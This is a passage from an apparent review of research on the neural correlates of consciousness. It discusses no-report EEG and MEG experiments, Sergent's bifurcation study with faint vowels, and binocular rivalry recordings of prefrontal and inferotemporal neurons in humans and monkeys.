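The consortium planned a screening session to select players who would see some pictures and miss others. To qualify for the MEG and EEG recordings, players had to report between 5 and 32 of 40 pictures, and report seeing a picture in no more than four of ten empty places. The second limit is generous, so some of the trials counted as seen could be false alarms.

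Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues presented MEG and EEG results at conferences in March and May (*Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, 2026). Pitts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the posters but no paper, so the results are provisional.

One third of the trials included a question. On these trials, brain responses to pictures that players reported seeing differed from responses to unreported ones in a sequence of waves:

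- The VAN occurred at about 220 to 270 ms.
- The fcN2 occurred at about 320 to 550 ms, together with a positive wave over both sides of the back of the head.
- The P3b occurred at about 800 to 1,000 ms.

The P3b came 300 to 500 ms after the question, which is a normal delay if the question evoked it but very late for a response to the picture, which had already disappeared. To answer correctly, players must have seen the picture before the question, yet the P3b came only when they had to use what they had seen.

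This timing also bears on the idea, raised by Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with letters and digits, that the P3b marks entry into working memory. If players stored each picture as soon as they saw it, the P3b should have come before the question. A defender could reply that the picture stayed in a brief sensory memory and entered working memory only when the arrow showed that it mattered. The question would then have triggered both the storage and the P3b.

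### Classifier labels in place of reports

The other two thirds of the trials had no question, so participants didn't report whether they saw those pictures. Pitts and colleagues trained a classifier on the trials with reports and used it to label the rest as seen or unseen. On the trials without a question, they found the VAN, the fcN2 and the accompanying positive wave, but no P3b.

Labelling trials in this way can create the waves that researchers hope to find. Suppose that seeing had no effect on the voltage at 250 ms, which varied only through random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. If a classifier called every trial with a negative voltage "seen" and every other trial "unseen", the averages for the two groups would be about −8 and +8 microvolts. The difference would be a "VAN" of about −16 microvolts made entirely of noise. A real classifier combines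 many measurements, so it would produce a much smaller false difference at any one electrode and moment.

How serious this is depends on the signals the classifier uses. If it sorts trials by their EEG between 200 and 550 ms, finding a VAN and an fcN2 in the sorted trials proves little. Sorting by MEG and then examining the EEG would only partly help, because both instruments pick up the same brain activity, including activity unrelated to the picture.

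Eye measurements can provide a more independent label. Aksen, Kronemer and Prince (2018) trained a classifier on pupil size, eye movements and blinks in trials with reports, and found that it could also classify trials without reports with confidence. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022) again found no late positivity when people did not have to report. Labels from the eyes are not wholly separate from brain activity either, since arousal affects both the pupil and the EEG, but using them avoids selecting trials directly by the waves in question.

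The classifier is hardly necessary for the VAN and the fcN2 in the video-game experiment. Trials with and without a question are identical for the first 500 ms, and players can't know which kind they are in. The VAN ends well before the question, and most of the fcN2 also comes before it, so answering can't produce these waves. If the questions come at random, pictures that players see but aren't asked about should evoke the waves as often as seen pictures they are asked about.

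The classifier matters more for the missing P3b, which would have to be absent after pictures that people really saw. Wrong labels shrink any difference between the two groups. If half the pictures are seen and the classifier labels a proportion a of each kind correctly, a true difference d shows up as:

observed difference = (2a − 1) × d

With 70% correct labels, a 3-microvolt P3b would appear as 1.2 microvolts, and at 50% it would disappear. A missing P3b is therefore informative only if the labels are accurate enough for a real one to be detected.

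In the trials with a question, where players' own answers supplied the labels, the P3b still did not appear at its usual time after the picture. The overlapping fcN2 might have hidden a small P3b, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which people saw pictures without needing to use them.

Even an excellent classifier only predicts what people would have reported. If a player sees a face faintly and cautiously answers no, the classifier learns to label that kind of brain activity as unseen. Block points out in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* that no-report experiments use some people's reports to calibrate their indicators of consciousness. In the video game, the calibrating reports come from the same people in the same session, which avoids differences between individuals. But if people can have experiences that they sincerely deny, as Lamme believes,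 the classifier will label those trials as unseen too. Its labels can replace reports in studies of what people can report, but they can't help determine whether people experience more than that.

### Two stages or another effect of the task

Pitts and colleagues conclude that the VAN may not be enough for awareness and that the fcN2, with its accompanying positive wave, may reflect a necessary second stage. On this reading, the VAN marks the point at which visual cortex has combined features into an organised content, such as a face. The fcN2 marks minimal access, in which that content can influence other systems even if the person never reports it. The P3b comes later, when a task requires the content.

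Pitts and Mudrik have also defended the theory behind this reading. Mudrik and colleagues argue that phenomenal content and access are two necessary conditions for a single kind of consciousness, so they would class content that meets only one condition as unconscious.

The main earlier evidence for the fcN2 comes from a 2024 experiment with masked faces. The wave tracked visibility only when people did not report, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that a large P3b had hidden it when people did report. The video game experiment supports that explanation. It delayed the question so that the P3b no longer overlapped the fcN2, and the fcN2 appeared on trials with reports.

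Other candidates for a separate fcN2 are the negative wave over the front of the head in the 2020 experiment with masked drawings and a result from a hearing experiment. In *Dissociating neural correlates of consciousness and task relevance during auditory processing*, Schlossmacher, Dellert and colleagues presented spoken words that people could fail to notice, again in three physically identical conditions. But a separate fcN2 is hard to identify in hearing, because the auditory counterpart of the VAN is also largest over the front and centre of the scalp, so a negative wave there could belong to either stage.

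The fcN2 also varied in timing, occurring at 250 to 290 ms with masked faces and at 320 to 550 ms in the video game. A later wave is reasonable when pictures appear away from the centre of a busy screen, but as with the VAN, flexible timing makes it easier to identify any suitable difference as the expected wave. The positive wave at the back of the head may not be a separate event, since a single source in the brain can make the voltage negative on one part of the scalp and positive on another.

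If the fcN2 is necessary for awareness, it should also have appeared when people noticed the irrelevant squares in the 2012 experiment. Pitts and colleagues saw no further widespread activity after the two negative waves in phase 2. This is evidence against a necessary second stage, but it isn't strong, because people probably missed many of those squares and the researchers were not looking for an fcN2. It would be useful to reanalyze the recordings from only the people who said they saw the squares often.

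The fcN2 may also be an effect of the task. Players know that a question may follow any picture, so noticing a picture gives them a reason to prepare for one. "No report" in this experiment means only that no question followed. In the 2024 experiment, people in the no-report half had no reason to expect questions about the faces after each trial. Because the fcN2 appeared in both experiments, preparing for a question is unlikely to explain the wave in general.

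Distraction is harder to exclude as an explanation for the fcN2. In both experiments, people were busy with another task when a picture caught their attention, so the fcN2 could reflect noticing the interruption and returning to that task. It would then follow awareness without being part of it. Similar negative waves over the front of the head occur when people hold back a response.

The Cogitate design includes a condition that could test this. Participants watch a replay of the game, ignore the game itself and press a button whenever they see a face, but not when they see an object. In other runs, they respond to objects instead. The pictures no longer interrupt their task, so the fcN2 should shrink or disappear if it reflects distraction. If it reflects access, it should remain for both faces and objects, including those that require no button press.

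Supporters of each main theory can accommodate the sequence of waves. According to the protocol, GNWT predicts ignition at about 300 to 500 ms for every picture a person sees, whatever the task, with information about the picture in prefrontal cortex. The fcN2 occurs at about that time, so a workspace theorist could use it as the scalp sign of ignition in place of the P3b, which failed in that role. The VAN would then be preconscious preparation. A defender of RPT could treat the VAN as the sign of experience and the fcN2 as the sign of access. The MEG recordings might help show whether the fcN2 comes from prefrontal cortex.

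If the VAN is only a first stage, its activity should sometimes occur without an fcN2 on unseen trials. The game also lets researchers look for this activity by comparing unseen pictures with trials that had no picture. The usual subtraction of unseen from seen trials would partly cancel it.

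## Faint sounds and a late split in brain activity

The VAN, the fcN2 and the P3b are all differences between averages. Claire Sergent, who had worked with Dehaene on the 2005 attentional blink experiment, and her colleagues looked instead at how much the brain's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. If ignition is all-or-none, a stimulus near the threshold of perception should evoke a strong late response on some trials and almost none on others. They tested for this split, which they call a "bifurcation", using faint speech sounds, with and without report, in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021).

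### Vowels in noise

Researchers recorded EEG while twenty French speakers listened to continuous noise in which a synthetic voice sometimes spoke one of two vowels for 200 ms. The vowels were 13, 11, 9, 7 or 5 decibels (dB) fainter than the noise, so −5 dB was the loudest level. Each session had 960 trials, 160 at each level and 160 with noise alone.

In the active session, participants waited at least two seconds after each vowel, then identified it and rated how well they had heard it on an 11-point scale. In the passive session, on another day, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them. Each trial ended with a green circle to click on, a quiz question, a "click to continue" message or the question "What is on your mind just now?" The order of the two sessions varied between participants.

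In the active session, the threshold for identifying the vowels lay between −9 and −7 dB. At these levels the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale. The instructions may have made the clusters more distinct, because participants were supposed to choose zero if they heard nothing and use the right half of the scale only for vowels they were certain about.

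### One state or two

An average response of 5 microvolts can come from 5 microvolts on every trial, or from 0 on half the trials and 10 on the rest. The average can climb steeply with loudness in either case. Sergent and colleagues therefore do not accept a steep climb as proof of a split, although earlier studies, including the one with masked digits, had treated it as a sign of one.

The variation between trials is more informative. If a proportion p of trials is in a high state, the two states are d microvolts apart, and unrelated brain activity adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, then:

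variance across trials = σ² + p(1 − p)d²

The last term is zero when all trials are in the same state and largest when p is 0.5. Two-state responses should therefore vary most near the threshold and less for sounds that people almost always hear or almost always miss.

The standard deviation can rise only slightly at the threshold. If the two states are 10 microvolts apart and the noise is 10 microvolts, the increase is from 10 to about 11.2, and the two clusters blur into a single hump. To reduce the noise in the recordings, the researchers trained a decoder to combine the signals from all 64 electrodes and distinguish the loudest vowels from acoustic noise alone. They then measured how strongly the activity on each trial resembled the response to a vowel.

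Until about 200 ms after the vowel began, this measure varied equally at all levels or slightly more for louder vowels. From about 250 ms, it varied most near the threshold.

The researchers also compared two statistical models of the single trials. The one-state model was a bell curve whose centre shifted with loudness. The two-state model mixed two bell curves, one fixed at the level for noise alone and one higher. They fitted each model to four fifths of a person's trials and tested it on the rest, so that a more flexible model would not do better just by fitting random variation. The one-state model did better until 250 ms and again after 700 ms, while the two-state model did better for most of the period in between.

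The vowels people missed provided another test of whether there are one or two states. If there is only one, louder missed vowels should evoke more activity than quieter ones, but if there are two, all missed vowels should evoke the same activity as noise alone. Between 300 and 400 ms, the recordings closely matched the two-state prediction.

The two-state model could also predict which vowels people would report hearing, although the researchers had fitted it without using any of their answers. Given one heard and one unheard trial, it ranked the heard one higher more than 75% of the time.

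This is good evidence that late responses fall into two groups, but weaker evidence for the self-sustaining feedback that GNWT uses to explain them. In the one-state model, variability could only change in proportion to the average response, so it could not peak at the threshold. A different one-state model could produce that peak. For example, a response might grow smoothly from 0 to 10 microvolts as its input grows from 4 to 6. If random variation puts the input at 4 on half the trials and at 6 on the others, the responses form two clusters, even though an input of 5 would evoke a response of 5 microvolts.

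### Graded hearing

The auditory counterpart of the VAN usually occurs before the split. Sergent and colleagues think activity this early is probably preconscious, because it does not yet divide into two states. Their argument depends on the assumption that hearing itself is all-or-none.

Doll, Dykstra and Gutschalk challenge that assumption in *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity* (2024). They asked 17 people to rate faint tones on a six-point scale from "confident that it was absent" to "confident that it was present". Activity in auditory cortex between 100 and 400 ms tended to increase with the rating. Even when people thought a tone was probably absent, their confidence gave some information about whether one had been played, which is hard to explain if all unheard tones leave the brain in the same state.

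Doll and colleagues then tried to predict the average activity at each rating. A one-state model explained 85% of the variation and a two-state model 83%. A model in which unheard tones evoke no activity in auditory cortex explained 61%. The first two models fit too similarly to choose between them, and because all the tones were meant to be equally hard to hear, the experiment could not test whether responses vary most near the threshold. The results therefore don't contradict the late split, but they show that the early negativity could track an experience that comes in degrees.

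### The same sounds without a task

In the passive session, the P300 disappeared. From about 250 ms, the voltage over the top of the head became negative instead of positive. Other late activity continued until about 700 ms, and after 300 ms it again varied most at intermediate levels, now −7 to −5 dB. A shift towards louder vowels makes sense if people were listening less closely. But the finding that variability dropped at even louder levels depends largely on an extra level of −3 dB, which the researchers added for only the last ten participants.

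To see how the two late responses were related, the researchers trained a decoder on one session and tested it on the other. A decoder trained on the active session captured nearly all the late activity in the passive session, but one trained on the passive session captured only part of the late activity in the active session. This suggests the active response contains the passive one plus something extra. Sergent and colleagues identify the extra part as the P300 proper and attribute it to making a decision.

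They also estimated where the activity came from. In both sessions, areas around auditory cortex and in the lower part of the frontal lobe seemed to remain active beyond 250 ms. The supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, was active only when people had a task.

The frontal result is uncertain because EEG source estimates can wrongly place temporal lobe activity in the nearby frontal lobe. Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that the late activity in the passive session may have been confined to the temporal lobe, which would fit its distribution over the scalp. They still favour a wide network because the two sessions differed only in small frontal areas. If listening with a task involves a wide network, they argue, most of that network should remain active without a task. They add that late, sustained activity usually accompanies activity across the brain. Both arguments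 are indirect, and Sergent and colleagues recommend fMRI to settle the question.

The results did not depend on whether the active or the passive session came first. Seven other people who did only the passive session showed the same late activity, and five who heard pure tones instead of vowels showed a similar split.

### The global playground

Sergent and colleagues interpret the late passive activity as covert conscious access, in which a sound becomes available to many brain areas even though nobody has asked about it. They call the network responsible a "global playground", whose areas share the sensory content and maintain it for several hundred milliseconds, but with "no specific agenda". When a task requires a decision, more areas join in and the playground becomes the global workspace. The sound of a car door might engage only the playground in a person reading at home, whereas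 someone waiting for a visitor would use the same sound to decide whether to get up.

Under this proposal, GNWT still requires a late all-or-none event for consciousness, but no longer requires the P3b or the systems that decide and report. This sense of access is closer to Block's, since a content can be poised for use without being used. But the proposal still treats consciousness as a form of access, so it offers no separate signal for phenomenal consciousness.

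One can see the result as saving the ignition theory. The P3b was only a sign of ignition recorded at the scalp, whereas the split follows from the theory's central idea that distant brain areas excite one another. The passive session tested that idea, because the split could have disappeared along with the P300. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite the experiment as evidence that the brain "tips one way or the other" at the threshold, and they describe ignition as a sustained state in prefrontal cortex and many other circuits.

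This can also be read as a case of supporters revising their theory after a prediction failed. Sergent and colleagues say that their results invalidate GNWT's claims about the P300. The remaining prediction, a late split, is also easier to satisfy, since such a split could arise within the temporal lobe without any broadcast. Filimonov and colleagues describe the playground as keeping a crucial role for frontal cortex, but the original experiment did not settle whether frontal cortex has that role.

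The experiment supports ignition as a claim about timing and about two kinds of response. It does little to support the claim that ignition broadcasts a content across the brain, which distinguishes GNWT from a theory that places experience in sensory cortex. If better recordings located the passive response only in auditory areas, it would be wrong to call the playground global.

### Whether people heard the unreported vowels

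On most passive trials, nobody checked whether the participant had heard anything. The argument that they did is that the high state went with hearing a vowel in the active session, so when a similar state occurs in the passive session, the person probably heard a vowel then too.

The probability that a person in the high state heard the vowel depends on how often people hear the vowels. Suppose the high state follows 80% of heard vowels and 20% of unheard ones. If people hear half the vowels, they heard the vowel on 80% of high-state trials. If they hear only a fifth, the figure falls to 50%, although the brain signal is just as accurate.

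People can hear far fewer faint sounds when they aren't listening for them. In another experiment by Doll and colleagues, 14 people first listened for changes in noise, without knowing that faint tones were also being played. Afterwards, none of them reported having heard any tones, and the tones had evoked no significant negativity in auditory cortex. When the same people later listened for the tones, they detected about 35% of them. Sergent and colleagues' participants had no competing sounds to listen for, so the share of sounds they heard probably fell less without a task.

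The question about what was on people's minds provides a partial check. Participants could answer "the sound", "the task", "my thoughts" or "nothing/I feel sleepy", and chose "the sound" 19% of the time. Activity between 250 and 700 ms after the vowel predicted whether they would choose it.

This is the best evidence that the late passive activity is related to awareness, but it has other possible explanations. People chose "the sound" more often after louder vowels, which should also produce the high state more often, and the analysis combined all the loudness levels, so loudness alone could account for part of the prediction. Attention could account for another part, since someone who happens to be listening may both respond more strongly and have the sound in mind later. The question also came at least two seconds after the vowel. A person could have heard the vowel clearly and then started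 thinking about something else, or could have answered "the sound" while thinking about the noise.

The passive session also involved some reporting. After each block of 48 trials, a questionnaire asked participants on how many trials they had heard a vowel. This gave them a reason to notice the vowels, and perhaps to keep a rough count, even if they had not done the active session first.

The same uncertainty affects a possible medical use. Sergent and colleagues suggest playing sounds of different strengths to patients who cannot communicate and looking for the split. Unlike the local-global test, this would not require them to understand instructions or count anything. But these patients can't do an active session, so doctors would have to assume that the high state accompanies hearing in a damaged brain as it does in a healthy one.

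Even a perfect check on each trial would show only whether people had access to the sound, and Lamme could still say they had experienced some of the vowels they denied hearing.

### Looking for the split in vision

In a conference talk, *Bifurcation dynamics*, Sergent (2025) said that she and her colleagues had found such splits across several types of stimuli and in fMRI, MEG and intracranial recordings as well as EEG. Other researchers' results in vision are less consistent. For example, Cohen and colleagues found only a hint of the split and no stable late activity when participants viewed masked faces without reporting what they saw.

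The masks may have contributed to that result. *Decoding EEG Bifurcation Dynamics Around Visual Detection Threshold in No-Report* (Nicolacoudis, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Pitts's laboratory, used no masks. It presented striped patterns in moving visual noise at five levels of contrast. At the highest contrast, decoding showed stable patterns of activity at 200 to 400 ms and at 400 to 600 ms. Decoding accuracy rose with contrast along a curve much like that of people's reports.

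But accuracy at each contrast is an average over many trials, so this curve could come from one state or two. The thesis also compared "seen" with "unseen" patterns by comparing high contrasts with low ones, so the stimulus differed as well as the experience. *Investigating Bifurcation Dynamics and Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (Kasraeian and Samaha, 2025) announced plans for another visual EEG experiment with and without report.

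Recordings from inside the skull could help locate the split. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) describes an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which nine patients reported on faint striped patterns. The onset times of activity related to seeing in the prefrontal cortex formed two clusters. This finding concerns when activity began, not whether the same stimulus produced two levels of activity, and it came from a task with reports.

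A larger experiment, with 29 patients, supports a rival explanation, that the brain gradually adds up sensory evidence. François Stockart, who had worked on the vowel experiment, and his colleagues reported the results in *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*. When patients responded to faint faces immediately, activity in visual cortex, the lower frontal lobe and the insula (a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) rose at a rate related to how quickly they answered. Stockart's thesis, *Electrophysiological and computational study of the role of evidence accumulation*, adds that signals in visual cortex also distinguished seen from unseen faces when patients answered after a delay, and strong from weak faces when they only watched.

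The passive-viewing comparison shows that visual cortex responds to the strength of a face even when patients have no task, but not that they saw the stronger faces and missed the weaker ones. However, gradual accumulation could also produce two groups of trials, if people see a face only when the total reaches a certain level. The split could then begin in visual cortex and would not in itself be evidence of a broadcast to the rest of the brain.

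## Binocular rivalry and the prefrontal cortex

If the brain broadcasts what a person sees, the broadcast should reach prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. Researchers have long disagreed about whether activity there contributes to experience or results from it. GNWT and many higher-order theories give prefrontal cortex a central role. Higher-order theories hold that a person experiences something only if the brain also represents its own state of perceiving it. RPT and IIT treat most prefrontal activity as a consequence of experience.

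Block (2019) thinks this dispute over the front and the back of the brain reflects a more basic one about whether consciousness is cognitive or perceptual. Finding a correlate of experience in prefrontal cortex wouldn't settle that question, because some prefrontal neurons respond selectively to faces or to movement, much as neurons in visual cortex do.

The main evidence comes from fMRI, electrodes inside the brain and patients with brain damage. Many of the experiments use binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image and perception switches between them every few seconds. The person sees something the whole time, so researchers can compare one conscious content with another while the images stay the same.

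### Reading the percept from the eyes

When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If one eye receives a pattern drifting left and the other a pattern drifting right, both eyes slowly follow whichever direction the person currently perceives. If one image is brighter, pupil size also indicates which image the person perceives, because the pupils shrink when the brighter one dominates.

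*Perceptual Rivalry*, a 2011 paper that introduced both reflexes as measures of rivalry, found that the reflexes changed gradually around a switch. People's reports did too when they used a joystick instead of a button. Researchers therefore have no exact moment of switching with which to align brain activity. The paper also notes that attention can affect both rivalry and brain activity. Attending to one image makes it dominate for longer, and distraction slows the switching.

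### Frontal activity when perception switches

Earlier fMRI studies had asked people to report each switch in what they saw, and had found activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, researchers concluded that conscious experience needs higher-order processes. In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues tested whether reporting caused this activity. They showed people striped patterns that drifted in opposite directions in the two eyes, and had them either report what they saw or just watch. People's eye reflexes matched their reports, so the researchers could use the reflexes to time the switches when people just watched.

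Frässle and colleagues compared rivalry with a replay, in which both eyes saw the same pattern and its direction actually changed. When participants reported what they saw, rivalry produced more activity than replay in visual, parietal and frontal areas. When they only watched, the frontal difference almost disappeared, while the visual and parietal differences remained. The researchers concluded that the frontal activity reflected introspection and action.

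The replay condition limits what this result can show, because people see one direction of motion give way to the other in both conditions. Subtracting replay from rivalry therefore removes any activity that accompanies the new percept and leaves only activity specific to switches that the brain produces by itself. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* also argues that the drop in frontal activity is hard to interpret as evidence about consciousness. The experiment shows that most of the extra frontal activity depends on report, but it can't show whether prefrontal cortex represents what the person sees between switches.

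The frontal lobe may also help start the switches between percepts. In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, neurons on the inner surface of the frontal lobe changed their firing up to 2 seconds before patients reported a switch. During replay, the change began at least half a second later than during rivalry, so preparing to report can't explain all of the early activity. In monkeys that reported nothing, bursts of slow activity in prefrontal cortex also preceded spontaneous switches. Such activity could be a prerequisite for the new percept, in Aru and colleagues' sense, without being part of the experience.

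In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014) replied to Frässle and colleagues that researchers trying to exclude the consequences of experience must take care not to exclude relevant evidence too. Their group had found such evidence by recording from single neurons.

### What monkey prefrontal neurons follow

In 2012, Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of macaques during binocular flash suppression, a version of rivalry in which one eye sees an image for a second or two before a different image appears to the other eye. The new image usually takes over perception, although the old one is still being shown. Most of the neurons that responded more to one image, such as a face, than to another changed their firing with the image the monkey presumably saw. The monkeys did not have to report anything.

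However, flash suppression requires a new image, which sends a strong signal forward through the visual system. The prefrontal neurons might have responded to that signal rather than to the percept. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, therefore continued each trial after the flash suppression and waited for perception to switch spontaneously. The experimenters showed one eye a pattern drifting upwards and the other a pattern drifting downwards, and the monkeys' eye movements showed which direction they perceived. On control trials, the experimenters changed the direction themselves. The two monkeys had never learned to report what they saw.

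An array of 96 electrodes in each monkey yielded 987 "units", each a single neuron or a few neurons that Kapoor and colleagues could not tell apart. The table covers only units that preferred one direction on the control trials. They identified these units separately for the two phases.

| | Flash suppression | Spontaneous rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Units that preferred one direction | 342 | 364 |
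| Fired more on average when the monkey perceived that direction | 288 (84%) | 277 (76%) |
| Of all the selective units, those with a significant difference of this kind | 184 (54%) | 147 (40%) |
| Fired significantly more when that direction was suppressed | 10 (3%) | 15 (4%) |

The 76% and 40% figures come from the same recordings, and 40% is the safer figure to quote for cells that reliably followed the percept. Among the most selective units, the share that followed the percept rose to 40 of 46 (87%), similar to what earlier experiments had found in the temporal lobe of monkeys that did report what they saw. The units are not all different neurons, because the electrodes stayed in place and could record the same neuron on several days. During flash suppression, 60% of selective units followed the percept significantly in one monkey, but only 21% did in the other.

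The researchers then trained a decoder on control trials and used it to read the percept during rivalry. Accuracy reached 95% when they combined recordings from both monkeys. Since the decoder was trained only on real changes in direction, its success suggests that prefrontal cortex represents a perceived direction in much the same way whether the stimulus or the brain causes it.

Eye movements could have produced this result, because they followed the percept by design and prefrontal cortex helps to control them. To check, Kapoor and colleagues recorded 581 of the units while the monkeys either followed a drifting pattern or kept their eyes on a fixed spot. A decoder trained in one condition worked in the other. The units distinguished the directions equally well in both conditions for the first 500 ms, but later did so better when the eyes were free to move. Eye movements therefore contribute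 to the signal but don't account for all of it. The check used one pattern at a time, so it doesn't directly rule out an effect of eye movements during rivalry.

A monkey can notice a switch without training, and Block objects that a changing percept invites thought even when nobody asks about it. An earlier paper from the group, *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* (Kapoor, Besserve and colleagues, 2018), reported that separate groups of prefrontal neurons represent the phase of the task and what the monkey perceives. This makes it less likely that task signals are being mistaken for percept signals, but a monkey's thoughts about an image would also depend on which image it saw, so the result doesn't rule out that the neurons reflect those thoughts.

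Showing images in rapid succession is another way to limit such thoughts. Bellet, Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding rapidly presented visual stimuli from prefrontal ensembles*, could identify each image in a rapid stream from the activity of monkey prefrontal neurons. The information about one image faded quickly as the next one arrived. The monkeys had little time to reflect on each image, but perhaps also too little to see every image consciously, so the activity could be an unconscious signal passing through prefrontal cortex.

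### Content without a rise in activity

The fMRI and monkey studies measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. Kapoor and colleagues found neurons with opposite preferences close together across the electrode array. Suppose a small patch of cortex contains 1,000 neurons that prefer upward motion and 1,000 that prefer downward motion. Each neuron fires 10 times a second when the animal perceives the neuron's preferred direction and 5 times a second otherwise. The patch produces 15,000 spikes a second whichever direction the animal perceives, even though every neuron's firing rate changes when perception switches.

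fMRI roughly follows the total activity in such a patch, so it would detect nothing here. In practice, the numbers are rarely so even. With 1,020 "up" neurons and 980 "down" neurons, the total is 15,100 when the animal perceives upward motion and 14,900 when it perceives downward motion. A neighbouring patch with the opposite imbalance changes in the opposite direction. Averaging over the whole area cancels these changes, but a decoder can learn which patches rise and which fall.

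A decoder can also combine many differences that are individually too weak to notice. Let d′ be the difference between the average responses to two percepts, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If n patches have the same d′ and independent noise, the best possible accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ(d′√n / 2)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 0.2, a single patch gives an accuracy of 54%, hardly better than guessing, while 100 patches together give 84%. Real decoders gain less from combining patches because noise in neighbouring patches is usually correlated.

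Hatamimajoumerd, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*, found this combination in people. They compared visible pictures with masked ones, using a design much like that of the 2020 experiment with masked drawings. Visible pictures strongly activated the frontal lobe only when people reported them. Even without report, a decoder could distinguish visible from masked pictures using frontal activity. Reporting made no difference in parietal cortex or the visual areas behind and below it.

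This experiment decoded visibility, whereas the monkey recordings revealed which of two things the animal perceived. If the masking only changed how strong a signal reached the frontal lobe, a decoder could detect that difference even if the frontal lobe contributed nothing to the experience. Successful decoding also doesn't establish that the brain uses the information. But it does rule out the simplest interpretation of the missing frontal activity, that the frontal lobe has no information about what people see when they don't report it. The first Cogitate experiment also decoded some visual content from prefrontal cortex.

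In other fMRI recordings, average frontal activity persisted without report. Kronemer and colleagues showed people faint faces and used eye measurements to estimate which unreported faces they had seen. One group of 34 people reported on every face, and another group of 65 reported on only some. With and without report, activity after seen faces rose early in visual cortex, in frontal areas that control eye movements, and in the thalamus and other regions involved in arousal. It then rose in frontal and parietal networks for attention and control. Activity fell in the default mode network, which is usually more active when people aren't engaged in a task.

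Arousal could explain part of this, because it also affects the pupil measurements used to label the faces. The frontal changes largely remained after the researchers removed activity related to eye movements, but arousal can change without eye movements. An unexpected faint face is also more likely to attract attention than a clear drawing that has appeared many times. That may be why average frontal activity persisted in this experiment but not in the one with masked pictures.

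fMRI is too slow to order these events within a single second. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, electrodes in patients' prefrontal cortex picked up a difference between seen and unseen striped patterns from about 230 ms, early enough to coincide with the VAN. But the patients were reporting what they saw. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* raises the same problem for human recordings of connections within and beyond prefrontal cortex, and concludes that it is unclear whether they reflect perception or what follows it.

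### Suppressed images in visual cortex

Researchers who place experience at the back of the brain need to show that activity there follows the percept and not just the stimulus. The inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, seemed a strong candidate because most of its selective neurons follow the percept during rivalry. It also contains patches of neurons that respond mainly to faces.

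*A new no-report paradigm* (Hesse and Tsao, 2020) describes recordings from these face cells in macaques. Each eye's image contained a small spot to look at. When the spots jumped to different places, the monkey followed the one it could see, so its gaze showed which image it was perceiving. Many cells followed the percept, so the earlier findings did not depend on report. But on single trials the researchers could decode the suppressed image as well as the perceived one. A theory that treats any representation of a face in these cells as an experience of the face would predict that the monkey saw both.

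In a 2026 preprint, Janis Hesse, Doris Tsao and colleagues examined how the two representations share the same cells. Two macaques wearing red and cyan glasses saw a face with one eye and then a second face with the other, as Starr (2026) describes in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality*. Human volunteers who viewed such images reported seeing the second face, but the neurons recorded in the monkeys kept alternating between the activity patterns for the second face and the first. The patterns switched roughly every 60 ms in both prefrontal and inferotemporal cortex, according to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026).

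The finding is hard for both sides to explain. If the monkeys saw only the second face, visual and prefrontal cortex both held a strong, organised representation of the first face that the monkeys did not experience. A workspace theorist could say that 60 ms is too short for ignition, but the episodes for the perceived face were equally short. RPT's defenders could suggest that processing of the suppressed face lacked feedback, but the firing of these neurons alone cannot establish that.

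Starr reports that neurons responded more sharply to the features of the perceived face than to those of the suppressed one. Experience may therefore depend on how precisely neurons represent a face, or on another area that uses only one of the two patterns. Melloni praises the work in a Chinese news report on the preprint (侯, 2026, *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知*), but points out that it leaves open why the brain becomes conscious of one image and not the other.

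The researchers inferred the monkeys' percept from what people reported, so it is also less certain than in the 2020 experiment. A brief return of the first face, too short for people to notice or describe, would be hard to rule out in either species.

In the same news report, Panagiotaropoulos explains why earlier experiments missed the alternation. Researchers used to record one neuron at a time and average over many trials, which would hide changes this fast. His group's 2022 experiment recorded many neurons at once, but its decoders used time windows of 150 ms or more, long enough to include both images.

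However, averaging doesn't easily explain why the two experiments differ. If prefrontal neurons gave equal time and similarly strong responses to both images, their average firing over a long window would hardly depend on which one the monkey perceived. Yet in the 2022 experiment, the average d′ for the two directions was 0.27 during rivalry, not far below the 0.31 on control trials. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the neurons they recorded barely represented the suppressed direction. The alternation may be specific to faces, or strongest in the patches of cortex specialised for them. Applying the newer analysis to the 2022 recordings would directly test whether they contain a hidden alternation.

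### What damage to prefrontal cortex changes

These recordings are all correlational, so they can't establish that experience depends on prefrontal activity. In 2009, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues looked for causal evidence by testing patients with damage to limited parts of the prefrontal cortex. As in their earlier experiment with masked digits, they varied the delay between a target and a mask, and measured how well people identified the target and whether they said they had seen it.

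Patients needed a longer delay than healthy people before they reported seeing the target, especially if the damage was near the front of the left hemisphere. Cues that directed attention to the target did not remove the difference, which makes a simple failure of attention a less likely explanation. The damage affected reports of seeing the target more than success at identifying it. When patients said they had seen the target, they identified it about as well as healthy people.

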